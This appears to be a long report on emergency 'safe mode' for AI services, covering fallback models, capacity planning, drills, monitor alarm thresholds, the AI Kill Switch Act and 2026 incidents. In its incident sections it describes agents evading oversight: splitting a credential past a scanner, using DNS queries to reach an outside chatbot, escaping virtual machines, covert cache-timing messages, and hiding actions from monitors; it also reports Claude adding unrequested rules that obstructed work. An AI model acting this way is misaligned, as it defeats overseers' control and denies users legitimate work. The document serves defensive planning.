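Aircraft designers also go to great lengths to keep failures independent. In an AI service, one cause can easily disable several controls. Suppose monitoring and the approval gate each fail on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both fail on 0.01% of days. If a tenth of each control's failure days instead come from a shared cause, such as a stolen administrator password, both fail on about 0.108% of days, or about 11 times as often.

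In the same figures, the shared cause accounts for 0.1 of the 0.108 percentage points, so when both controls are out, the chance that a single cause is responsible is more than 90%. The FAA likewise warns airlines that a fault in one system can affect another. Two entries at once on the sample page should therefore trigger the general clause unless staff already know the causes are separate.

The chance of an AI service needing its backup could also rise as soon as the backup fails, whereas in the earlier aircraft calculation it was the same every day. An attacker who learns that monitoring is down may act during those four hours, and so may an agent that has gained access to the monitoring system. A provider cannot calculate a safe extension under these conditions, so the nuclear plants' risk-informed deadlines do not carry over to AI services.

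The rule about unlisted items does carry over, and it becomes more important. The provider should leave the model's own behaviour off the list, as airlines do with a wing. No entry should allow a model that sometimes attacks outsiders to keep its tools for three days with extra supervision. The list should cover only the equipment and people around the model, such as reviewers, logs, servers and monitors. These fail mostly for ordinary reasons that a provider can count, and staff can test whether they work.

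The lesson from Spanair applies even to these controls. If monitoring goes down because of a planned update, the four-hour entry can apply. If nobody knows why it went down, staff should stop the agents before looking for the cause. Critics can fairly object that software often fails without explanation, and that engineers facing a shutdown will be quick to write "planned update" in the log. A second person should therefore confirm the explanation, and the provider should count how often each entry is in use. The FAA similarly expects an airline supervisor to review the number of deferred items on each aircraft and the reason for every delay.

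AI providers can also set deadlines by judgement. The one-hour period in the nuclear clause had no published reason at first, yet it specified what operators had to do and when. A provider can start with short deadlines, record the reasoning, and adjust them after each rehearsal or emergency. Each page should apply to one fallback model and one version of the agent software. An airline that installs a new item on part of its fleet may not defer repairs to it until the FAA has approved a revised list. Likewise, a provider that adds a tool to its agents should keep it switched off in safe mode until the page covers it.

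## Building and rehearsing the switch to the fallback model

The sample rule page begins after customers have been switched to the fallback model. To make that switch, a provider has to bring an older model up to full service within minutes, and most of the work has to happen months before the emergency.

### Keeping an old model ready to run

Companies quickly retire models that could serve as fallbacks. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) lists GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 among the models due to leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after GPT-5's release. A company that removes a model from a product still has the files, but its engineers stop maintaining them. To run the model again, they need the weights, the program that serves them, the classifiers and standing instructions that went with them, and chips on which the old program still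 works. After a year of updates to the company's other systems, at least one of these may well no longer work with the others.

A fallback model is easiest to restore if it never stopped running. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, but brought it back by the next evening after loud complaints from users, according to Quartz. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly* reports that GPT-4o and other older models had stayed available through OpenAI's paid API. OpenAI could probably restore GPT-4o so quickly because it only had to reconnect a running model.

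A provider that shuts down an old model should regularly restart it from the stored files, which engineers call a cold start. Google recommends testing for this and describes an outage of its Calendar service in which the many existing tests did not help because they did not follow the same path as real use. For a fallback model, the test should run on the machines that would serve customers in an emergency, with requests arriving through the public interface.

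### How many machines the switch needs

An example with invented figures shows how large the reserve has to be. Suppose customers send 2,000 requests a second at peak. In an average request, the model reads 10,000 tokens, 9,000 of which the machine has already processed and cached earlier in the conversation, and writes 500. If one machine can read 100,000 new tokens a second or write 10,000, each request takes 0.01 seconds to read the 1,000 new tokens and 0.05 seconds to write the reply. At 0.06 machine-seconds each, 2,000 requests a second need 120 machines.

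The provider also needs spare clusters (groups of machines). Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* describes a service whose clusters can each handle 5,000 requests a second. A peak of 19,000 would need four clusters, so Google plans for six to have two spare. If the 120 machines form six clusters of 20, two spare clusters bring the total to 160 machines.

Even 160 machines are too few at the moment of the switch. Anthropic tells Claude Code users that each model has its own cache, so switching models recomputes the entire request. The fallback model must therefore read all 10,000 tokens the first time it receives a conversation, which raises the compute time for that request to 0.15 machine-seconds. If every customer moved at once, the provider would briefly need 300 machines. On most Claude models, changing the effort level mid-session also empties the cache, so suddenly capping the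 suspect model's reasoning would cause a surge too.

The provider can avoid the surge by moving customers in stages. Suppose 60 machines always run the fallback model, and the other 100 switch to it from the suspect model when the provider withdraws that model. The listed critical customers, who send 20% of the traffic, move immediately.

| Stage | Share of traffic moved | Machines for first requests | Machines for conversations already moved | Total |
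|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical customers, at once | 20% | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| When the other 100 machines are ready | 45% | 135 | 24 | 159 |
| Two minutes later | 25% | 75 | 78 | 153 |
| Two minutes after that | 10% | 30 | 108 | 138 |

The second stage cannot begin until the 100 machines have loaded the model. If the weights take up 1,000 gigabytes and all 100 machines copy them from shared storage that delivers 100 gigabytes a second in total, loading takes about 17 minutes. If each machine already has a copy on its own disk and reads it at 5 gigabytes a second, loading takes just over three minutes. Starting and checking the software takes another five minutes, so the second stage begins after about 22 minutes with shared storage or about eight with local copies. Storing a copy on every disk costs little compared with 100 idle machines, but the provider has to protect more copies of the weights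 from theft.

Until their turn comes, most customers get a notice that the service is busy, and their software tries again. Google shows how these retries can bring down a service that is only slightly overloaded. A server with a limit of 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. The clients resend those 100 a second later, in addition to the usual 10,100, and the excess grows every second. Brooker (2021) describes a pattern, well known to experienced engineers, in which a service can stay overloaded after the original trouble has passed. Clients give up waiting before the answers arrive and send new requests, so the servers work at full speed on answers that nobody receives.

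Reducing the load a little does not end such a collapse. In another of Google's examples, a service that began to crash at 11,000 requests a second would still be crashing at 9,000. If only 10% of its servers were healthy, the load might have to fall to about 1,000 for the service to recover. The provider should therefore reject excess requests before they reach the fallback model, tell clients to wait a random interval before retrying, and limit how often they may retry.

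### Rerouting in Claude

The best-documented running example is Anthropic's fallback from Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* sets out what happens on its API when a customer has turned the function on:

1. A classifier declines the request, either before the model answers or partway through.
2. The API sends the same request to the model that Anthropic recommends for that category of risk, or to the first of up to three models that the customer has named.
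3. The response names the model that answered and marks the point of the handover.
4. For about an hour, later requests in the conversation go straight to the fallback model.

A provider could not use this fallback unchanged for a safe mode. Only a classifier's refusal triggers it, so if Fable 5 itself is overloaded or fails, the customer gets the error. To withdraw a suspect model, the provider would need a separate rule that redirects every request addressed to it. Anthropic also warns customers that the API may try the original model again at any time, despite the one-hour memory, so in an emergency the suspect model's servers have to refuse such requests themselves.

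If the fallback model has no capacity, the API returns the original refusal with a success code, so monitoring that counts only errors will show a healthy service while customers get no answers. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alarm when the gap between them grows.

At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The first figure counts sessions and the second counts test tasks, which are probably more technical than everyday use. A safe mode would move all the traffic. If the 5% held for requests as well as sessions, Opus would then receive about 20 times its usual traffic from Fable 5.

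Many of these fallbacks were unnecessary, as Anthropic expected. It set the classifiers to catch requests that were probably harmless, and at launch they blocked almost all biology. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier, which reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. If the new boundary is right, at least that share of the earlier biology fallbacks were false alarms. People can now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it did not give a miss rate.

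In cybersecurity, by contrast, the classifier that Anthropic added at the end of June flags harmless coding and debugging more often, though it also blocks the technique reported by Amazon's researchers in more than 99% of cases. By November, Anthropic was reporting about 55% fewer blocks on Fable 5.2 than on Fable 5.1 in early tests, according to Le Goff's *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*. When an independent tester asked for a plan to make an application more secure, the answer still came from Opus 4.8. The biology classifier took two months to narrow, so a provider that writes new filters during an emergency should expect them to be crude until it ends.

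### Requests that the older model cannot handle

A request written for one model may fail on another, even a closely related one. Changes between neighbouring Claude models show the kinds of mismatch a provider has to find in advance, and how to fix them is a matter of judgement.

| What differs | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions | Fable 5.2 uses a new definition for operating a computer and, on most platforms, rejects requests with the earlier one (Anthropic's *Release notes*) | Store a definition for each model and swap them at the gateway |
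| How software demands a tool | OpenRouter tells developers moving to Fable 5.1 to stop forcing the model to use a tool and ask for it in the prompt | Restore the forced setting for the older model |
| Reasoning settings | Only Claude Sonnet 5.5 can limit its reasoning to the gaps between tool calls | Translate the setting, as Anthropic's API does by turning reasoning off on Sonnet 5 |
| Wording of prompts | Instructions to check work, written for earlier models, make Opus 5 check too much (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*) | Keep the old prompts and send them with the old model |
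| Reasoning so far | Other models cannot use Fable 5.2's reasoning, so the API drops it | Let the fallback model work from the visible conversation |

The last of these is useful if the suspect model may be misaligned, because it keeps that model's private notes from reaching the fallback, although the fallback still sees its visible answers. In Anthropic's system, if a classifier stops an answer partway while it is appearing on screen, the fallback model continues from the text already written. For answers delivered in one piece, the system discards the partial text and starts again, which is the better rule for a safe mode.

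Switching off functions can cause similar losses even if the model stays the same. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that changing the standing instructions or the list of tools mid-conversation invalidates the reasoning after that point. A provider that removes tools from a running agent should therefore expect the agent to lose that reasoning.

Anthropic's API sensibly catches some mismatches between requests and fallback models early. If a customer names a fallback model that does not support a feature in the request, the API rejects the request immediately, even though the main model could have answered it. The customer's engineers can find and fix the problem before they need the fallback.

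Some conversations will be too long for the fallback model's context window, which can vary by platform. Anthropic gives Opus 4.8 a window of a million tokens on most platforms but 200,000 on Microsoft Foundry. The provider can drop the oldest messages, have a model summarise them, or ask the user to start again. The suspect model should not write the summary, but the fallback model could summarise a 500,000-token conversation in three pieces of about 167,000 tokens. At the speeds in the earlier example, with 5,000 tokens for each summary, this takes 6.5 machine-seconds, as much as 43 first requests from ordinary conversations. The provider should therefore summarise only when a user asks, and not during the first few minutes after the switch.

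### Telling users which model answered

Claude users see a notice when their conversation moves to Opus, and a label shows which model wrote the answer. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. The same classifier may then fire again, because the original request is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check files, search results and stored memory, so Anthropic warns users that something they never typed can cause the switch.

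Anthropic's experience shows why a company should tell users when it degrades a service. *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (Infobae, 2026) reports that in Fable 5's first days the company secretly limited some answers about language-model research, to keep competitors from using it to build rival models. It removed the hidden limits on 10 June 2026. In November, when users complained that Claude was obstructing long machine-learning projects, Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that the company had trained it to sabotage work, but admitted that hiding the earlier limits had been a mistake. He attributed some of the trouble to Claude making extra rules for itself during long tasks and keeping them after they stopped being useful. That may be true, but a company that has secretly degraded answers before will have difficulty convincing users.

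OpenAI had a similar problem by accident on the day it launched GPT-5. A new router in ChatGPT assigned each prompt to one of four versions of the model, with an optional mode for longer reasoning, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT*. Part of the router, the "autoswitcher", failed for what chief executive Sam Altman called "a chunk of the day", and he wrote that GPT-5 had therefore "seemed way dumber" (post reproduced by Willison, 2025). Many prompts that needed the stronger versions had probably gone to weaker ones. Users could not see which version had answered, so they blamed the model. OpenAI promised to make it clearer which version was answering and to let people turn on longer reasoning themselves.

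The router kept returning answers while it was broken, so a count of failed requests would not have revealed the fault. A provider should watch what share of requests each model answers, and every minute send a few test questions that only the intended model answers correctly. For a safe mode, a fixed rule that sends all traffic to one model is less likely to break than a program that judges every prompt. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that OpenAI simplified its own system in December 2025 by removing automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its cheap Go plan.

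Telling users that safe mode is on reveals nothing about any particular request, because safe mode covers everyone. Notices about single requests are riskier because they let attackers learn when a classifier has caught them and adjust their wording until it does not.

### The engineers' case against fallbacks

Amazon's engineers almost never use fallbacks. In AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*, Jacob Gabrielson illustrates why with an outage from around 2001. Amazon's website had started to show shipping speeds beside its products. The supply-chain database that held this information could not handle the number of requests, so each web server kept a copy in a cache. If the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and every server queried the database at once. The database locked up, which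 took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide, because they depended on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the shipping speeds.

Gabrielson draws several objections from cases like this. Engineers cannot easily test a fallback, because they cannot reproduce the conditions in which it runs. The fallback may also fail, or add load to a system already in trouble. Its faults can stay hidden for years, until the people who wrote it have forgotten how it works. He also asks why, if the second method is good enough to rely on in a crisis, engineers don't use it all the time. Google also warns that a code path nobody uses often doesn't work.

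Most of this applies to a fallback model, and the database that collapsed under a sudden load closely resembles the capacity problem above. The last objection is weaker. Amazon's two methods were meant to produce the same shipping speeds, whereas customers want the newer model because it does more. A provider may have good reason to use that model until it learns that the model can't be trusted. Amazon's main alternative, making the primary system more reliable, does not help when the primary system is the danger. Other engineers are also less opposed to fallback. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* recommends planning for reduced service, as in Google Search, which concentrates on higher-ranked pages under heavy load.

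Gabrielson also recommends that a service run both methods continuously and treat both as valid, for instance by choosing at random between their answers, so that engineers notice quickly when either one breaks. If a fallback is essential, Amazon exercises it in production as often as possible. For the same reason, Google suggests regularly running a few servers close to overload.

Some AI fallback models already get regular use. Opus 4.8 takes flagged cyber requests from Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. In 2025 OpenAI planned for smaller versions of GPT-5 to take over when users reached their message limits (The Decoder, 2025). Flagged requests are not a typical sample, though. They show that Opus 4.8 can pick up a conversation about software vulnerabilities, but are little evidence of whether it can process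 a customer's invoices. OpenAI's smaller versions got more typical requests, but they would be poor substitutes if the main model were misaligned, because they are closely related to it.

The provider can get a better sample by sending the fallback model a random 1% of ordinary requests. Customers who pay for the newer model will object, so the provider should ask for volunteers and charge them less. If its privacy terms allow, it can instead send the fallback copies of real requests and discard the answers. This tests formats and speed without affecting anyone, but it can't show whether an agent finishes a job, because the copy must not repeat a payment the original request has already made. Neither method tests the full load. At the example's peak, 1% is 20 requests a second, and a switch would bring 2,000.

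### Drills and pass marks

Frequent small drills and occasional large ones can cover the difference. The intervals and marks here are judgements, based on the worked examples.

| How often | Drill | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| All the time | The fallback model answers 1% of ordinary requests | At most 0.25% fail because of the model |
| Weekly | Start one machine from stored files | Ready within 8 minutes, with a matching fingerprint |
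| Monthly | Give one cluster its full share of peak traffic, with empty caches | Excess requests rejected, no crash |
| Every three months | Run the whole mode for an hour with volunteer customers | The four marks below |
| After each new model or tool | Repeat the customers' workflows on the fallback | 95% of the workflows that the mode is meant to keep |

The suspect model should stop answering requests within five minutes of the order to switch. Critical customers should have the fallback model by then, and everyone else within 15 minutes of the order. Staff should measure both how long the suspect model takes to stop and how long service takes to return, because service can return quickly while a few servers are still running the suspect model.

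A workflow survives the switch if it ends with the right result, including any step that a person now has to approve. Overnight jobs that safe mode deliberately stops do not count. With 200 workflows in the test, a 95% survival rate has a margin of error of about three points either way.

The limit on failed requests has to be strict because small failure rates add up over a long task. If 1% of requests fail and a workflow needs 20 of them, only about 82% of workflows finish without a failure. For 95% to do so, no more than about 0.25% of requests can fail.

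**Queue at the approval gates.** For the 65 reviewers in the earlier example, a queue of 200 requests means a wait of about nine minutes, which is a reasonable limit. At 650 requests, the wait reaches the gate's 30-minute deadline. An older model may lengthen the queue by making more failed attempts, each needing approval.

After ten clean drills in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 26%, by the same reasoning as for a model's clean record. At one drill every three months, those ten take two and a half years. A year of clean weekly drills lowers the bound to under 6%, which is the main argument for small, frequent tests. Some drills should come without warning and at night, when the people who built the system are not there to help.

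Customers have to take part in the larger drills, because the provider can see whether the fallback model returned a valid answer but not whether the business task was completed, such as paying a supplier. Many customers are not ready. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by Kiteworks, in which 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security software, so it gains from alarming results. The security executives ITPro interviewed recommend starting with an inventory that lists each business process, the model it relies on, and the data and systems connected to it. The company can then choose its most important workflows for the next drill and name a substitute model for each.

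## Deciding when to enter the mode and when to leave it

Even a rehearsed switch to safe mode does not help until someone orders it. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. To avoid such delays, an operator can decide beforehand what evidence is enough to start safe mode, who may order it, and what happens if nobody decides in time.

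### Evidence that should start it

The examples in the table all come from 2026, and the responses are judgements.

| Evidence | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| An agent crosses a security boundary | An OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot from a closed training run | Stop that run and all others with the same access |
| A safeguard turns out not to work | The same incident disproved OpenAI's assumption that the model could not reach the internet | Remove tools from every model that relied on the safeguard |
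| Harmless-looking steps add up to evasion | An agent cut a credential in two so that a scanner would miss it | Pause the session, and enter safe mode if another session does the same |
| A model may be too capable for its safeguards | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks | Restrict tools before anything goes wrong |
| An outsider reports an attack by unknown agents | Hugging Face disclosed its intrusion | Search the logs, and restrict agents if they cannot settle the question |

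The split credential is the hardest of these to catch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, that tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after spotting an authentication token, which works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them while its program ran. Checking each action separately could have missed this, so OpenAI built a monitor that follows the whole sequence.

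OpenAI restricted Astra because of preliminary test results, not misbehaviour, and noted that the model had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. A trigger based on ability activates the mode earlier than one based on behaviour, but it gives staff no fault to find and repair. They can leave the mode only by showing that the safeguards hold against a model that capable.

### The 30-minute rule

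OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the clearest published rule for what to do when nobody is sure:

1. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates.
2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.
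3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces the activity.
4. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.
5. If those teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The last step puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. A team that is divided or still reading logs therefore pauses by default. The teams on call can make this decision without waiting for an executive.

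The two half-hours add up to an hour, which would have been fast enough in July, when agents took almost 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face's servers, but far too slow to stop Knight Capital's runaway trades. An operator whose agents move money needs a limit that software enforces within seconds, with people reviewing it afterwards.

The rule covers OpenAI's own research, not its customers. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it applies to evaluations with tools and to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Since 7 August it has also covered every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a workload adds roughly 20% to its inference compute, so a workload on 1,000 chips needs about 200 more. The operator needs this extra compute every day, even when nothing happens.

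The arrangement failed during the September incident. The run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether it should have. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, OpenAI stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer had acknowledged the alert, five times the half-hour in the August rule. Acknowledging an alert should therefore not end the 30-minute countdown. The software should pause the activity at 30 minutes unless someone has recorded why the alarm is false and a second person has agreed.

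The person who wants the work finished should not decide whether to dismiss the alarm. In the system for long-running models, the monitor can pause a session, and the user can restart it after judging the alarm false. This is convenient in ordinary use, but in an emergency, a user who is two days into a project has a strong incentive to judge the alarm false.

### How likely an alarm must be

As in the earlier threshold calculation, safe mode is worthwhile when the probability that the alarm is real exceeds the cost of the mode divided by the harm it would avert. That cost rises with every day in the mode. Suppose safe mode costs $2 million a day, an investigation takes three days, and the mode would avert $100 million of harm if the alarm is real. The total cost is $6 million, so the operator should enter safe mode if the alarm is more than 6% likely to be real.

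The probability that an alarm is real depends heavily on how often the monitor raises false alarms. Suppose a real emergency begins on one day in 500 and the monitor catches 80% of them, so genuine alarms occur on 0.16% of days. If false alarms occur on another 2% of days, about 7.4% of all alarms are real.

| Days with a false alarm | False alarms a year | Chance that an alarm is real | Longest stay worth its cost |
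|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2 | 24% | 12 days |
| 2% | 7 | 7.4% | 3.7 days |
| 5% | 18 | 3.1% | 37 hours |
| 10% | 36 | 1.6% | 19 hours |

A three-day stay is worthwhile in the first two rows and not in the others. The limit is about nine false alarms a year.

The monitor's value also depends on its false-alarm rate. If the operator enters the mode for three days at every alarm, the monitor saves a net $44 million a year at the lowest false-alarm rate and $11 million at the next lowest. If monitoring adds 20% to the cost of inference, it pays for itself on up to $220 million of inference a year at the lowest rate, but only $56 million at the next lowest.

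A quick check by staff can make a noisy monitor usable. If staff can identify four in five false alarms within half an hour and never dismiss a real one, a monitor with 36 false alarms a year becomes as useful as one with seven. Never dismissing a real alarm is difficult, and OpenAI's on-call staff dismissed one in June.

OpenAI's rule lets the activity continue while staff check, but with the example's figures, pausing first is cheaper. Half an hour of safe mode costs about $42,000. If the $100 million of harm builds up evenly over 13 hours, a half-hour delay in a real emergency costs about $3.8 million. Pausing first is therefore worthwhile whenever the alarm is more than 1.1% likely to be real, as it is in every row of the table. But these figures ignore the disruption of switching modes, which is much the same whether the mode lasts an hour or a day. So an operator should immediately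 pause the one agent or workload that raised the alarm, and use the half-hour to decide whether to extend the mode to everyone else.

The frequency of real emergencies is the least certain input. If they were ten times rarer, only about 3% of alarms from even the best monitor in the table would be real. For a developer's research systems, an estimate of one emergency every 500 days is probably too low, since OpenAI had serious incidents in July and September.

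### What the US government can order

When the US government wanted Claude Fable 5 withdrawn in June 2026, the Department of Commerce had to use an export law, which *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) calls awkward. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a dedicated power for such cases. According to the sponsors' summary, developers would have to be able to throttle, suspend or fully shut down their systems, with the response scaled to the severity of the incident.

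U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is weaker on gradual measures. It requires a company to be able to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. It lists slowing the system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving customers to a backup or an earlier version only as measures that the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall consider" when writing the rules. These measures resemble a safe mode but don't include human approval of actions. A company could therefore meet the mandatory requirements without having a safe mode.

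The graduated measures would apply on evidence of a credible risk. An emergency order has a stricter condition, because the Secretary must find that an incident has already occurred. Any of four events counts:

- a system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- unintended conduct by the system kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitor or a shutdown mechanism
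- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second requires damage, so an agent caught hiding its actions could be enough. It is less clear whether the last covers a jailbroken model that obeys a criminal. The developer did not intend the criminal's goal, but the bill's examples all concern systems that act against their instructions or safeguards.

None of this applies to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, or to other structured tests. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began in such a test and involved an unreleased model.

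A federal order would also be slow. The Secretary must first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and companies have 15 days to report an incident. An emergency involving a hosted model may be long over by then, so the power would matter mainly against a company that knew of a danger and refused to act. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), also doubts that the government could use the power quickly. He expects companies to do only the legal minimum, creating a "false baseline of safety". This objection is serious because the bill's minimum is an off switch. Making the graduated measures mandatory would partly answer it.

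The bill sets no conditions for lifting an order, even if the company has found and fixed the fault. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and if there is no answer by then, the request counts as refused. After that the company can go to a federal appeals court.

In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before its term ended, and he was due to join the House Democratic leadership in January.

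### How OpenAI ended its pauses

The best record of how a company leaves a restricted state comes from OpenAI, which limited its own research repeatedly in 2026.

| When | What OpenAI stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Before 20 July | Internal use of a model built for long tasks | Limited access returned after new tests and with a new monitor |
| From late July | Inference in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | A restricted way to run code returned fairly quickly, and other workloads returned one by one |
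| August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | It resumed after two weeks, but the largest planned run stayed on hold |
| 20 September to 1 October | The affected run, then all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work resumed after red-teaming and repairs, without internet access |

The July restriction took the longest to lift. On 18 August, four weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, a significant number of workloads were still paused. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first, which was sensible because that work helps explain what went wrong.

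Reports disagree about the date of the September incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, but OpenAI's incident report, as quoted by Business Standard, gives 20 September. The later date fits OpenAI's October statement, quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, that work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The 11 days are counted from the day of the incident, when OpenAI stopped a single run. It decided on the wider pause afterwards, so that pause lasted less than 11 days.

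The agent in that run was looking for the author of a blog post and could search only a stored copy of the web. It found that its environment could still send queries to the domain name system, the internet's address book, and used them to pass questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly answered a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more. Before restarting, OpenAI required further red-teaming and proof that it had closed the gap.

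### Tests for leaving

Staff should find the cause and then search for other faults like it. The September gap was easy to identify and close, but during the pause OpenAI also had teams of its own agents try to escape from the research systems. The agents found weaknesses in almost every service that OpenAI had kept connected for measurements, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also escaped from virtual machines, which isolate a program from the computer it runs on, and exchanged messages by timing how long data took to load from a processor's cache. If OpenAI had resumed as soon as it closed the original gap, all these routes would still have been open.

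Outsiders should test the fix, and OpenAI's record is weakest on this point. OpenAI based the restart on tests by its own agents, and a misaligned agent could find a useful escape route and not report it. OpenAI claimed only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found several new weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October, three weeks after the restart, METR and Redwood said they had not verified the fixes.

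An outside review need not delay leaving safe mode by much, since METR's July investigation took six days. The reviewers should choose their own methods and use a model unrelated to the one under suspicion.

Replaying past failures is a useful part of the test. Before OpenAI restored access to its long-running model, it reran a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that timed out but would otherwise have killed every process the model was allowed to stop on its machine. An outsider might have rated that miss as more severe. OpenAI also notes that a model does not always repeat its misbehaviour in a replay. Even after 20 replays without misbehaviour, the true rate could still be about 14%.

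The provider should then bring the suspect model back in stages, each long enough to test whether the fault has become rarer. If the original fault appeared in one session in 10,000, the provider needs 30,000 clean sessions to be 95% confident, by the 3/*n* rule, that the rate has fallen. In a service with a million sessions a day, returning 1% of them to the model takes three days to reach that number. Returning 10% takes about seven hours but exposes ten times as many customers at once. If the fault occurred only in long agent runs, only those runs count towards the 30,000. Staff should restore functions in the reverse of the order they switched them off, with background tasks last.

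During this period, software should return customers to safe mode at the first serious alarm, without a meeting, and the stages should start again. An alarm is now more likely to be real than it was before the emergency. Only 3% of alarms from the monitor with 18 false alarms a year were real then. If there is a 20% chance that the fix failed, and a failed fix would cause an incident on one day in ten, the chance of an incident on any given day is 2%. About a quarter of that monitor's alarms are then real, well above the 6% threshold.

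### Leaving too early and never leaving

OpenAI made the first of these errors when it resumed its cyber evaluations in early July, though the cause was a poor diagnosis and not necessarily commercial pressure. That pressure is still real, and OpenAI says its new security standards brought great cost and delays to its research. Managers can see the daily cost of safe mode in the accounts, but they see the harm from leaving too early only if something goes wrong.

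The people who approve the exit should therefore not be responsible for revenue. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to customers. It also says that an internal advisory group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Both steps are optional there, but an exit from safe mode should always go to such a body.

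The opposite error is a temporary restriction that nobody ends. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and will continue to do so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company has not said what those safeguards would be. The restriction may well be right, since a stored copy of the web is enough for training and most evaluations. But with no defined condition for ending it, it has become an ordinary rule, and OpenAI should plan and staff it as one.

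A permanent safe mode for customers would be much worse. Reviewers tire, the fallback model ages while attackers improve, and customers look for ways round the restrictions. Staff who expect the mode to last for months will hesitate to order it. The operator can guard against the mode becoming permanent by repeating the threshold calculation daily. If another day in the mode costs $2 million and would avert $20 million of harm in a real emergency, it is worthwhile as long as the probability that the danger is still present exceeds 10%. Only the investigation should lower that estimate, because a lack of monitor alerts is weak evidence that the danger has passed.

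Sometimes the investigation does not bring the probability down, perhaps because nobody can explain what the model did. The operator can still leave safe mode by replacing the suspect model with one that has passed the tests, then restoring agents and normal approvals. After the September incident, OpenAI similarly resumed its other training but decided not to continue with the model involved, even though that model's training had already correctly penalised the behaviour.

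## Emergency restrictions on deployed chatbots, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 mostly affected its own research. Four other cases affected the public, involving Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4o, xAI's Grok, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Each company used a measure similar to one part of a safe mode.

### Bing Chat and the turn limit

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft (2023) opened a preview of a new version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that ran on an OpenAI model. Ten days later the company had to restrict the chatbot. By then, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023), researchers and journalists had got it to become "emotional", reveal internal information or get confused.

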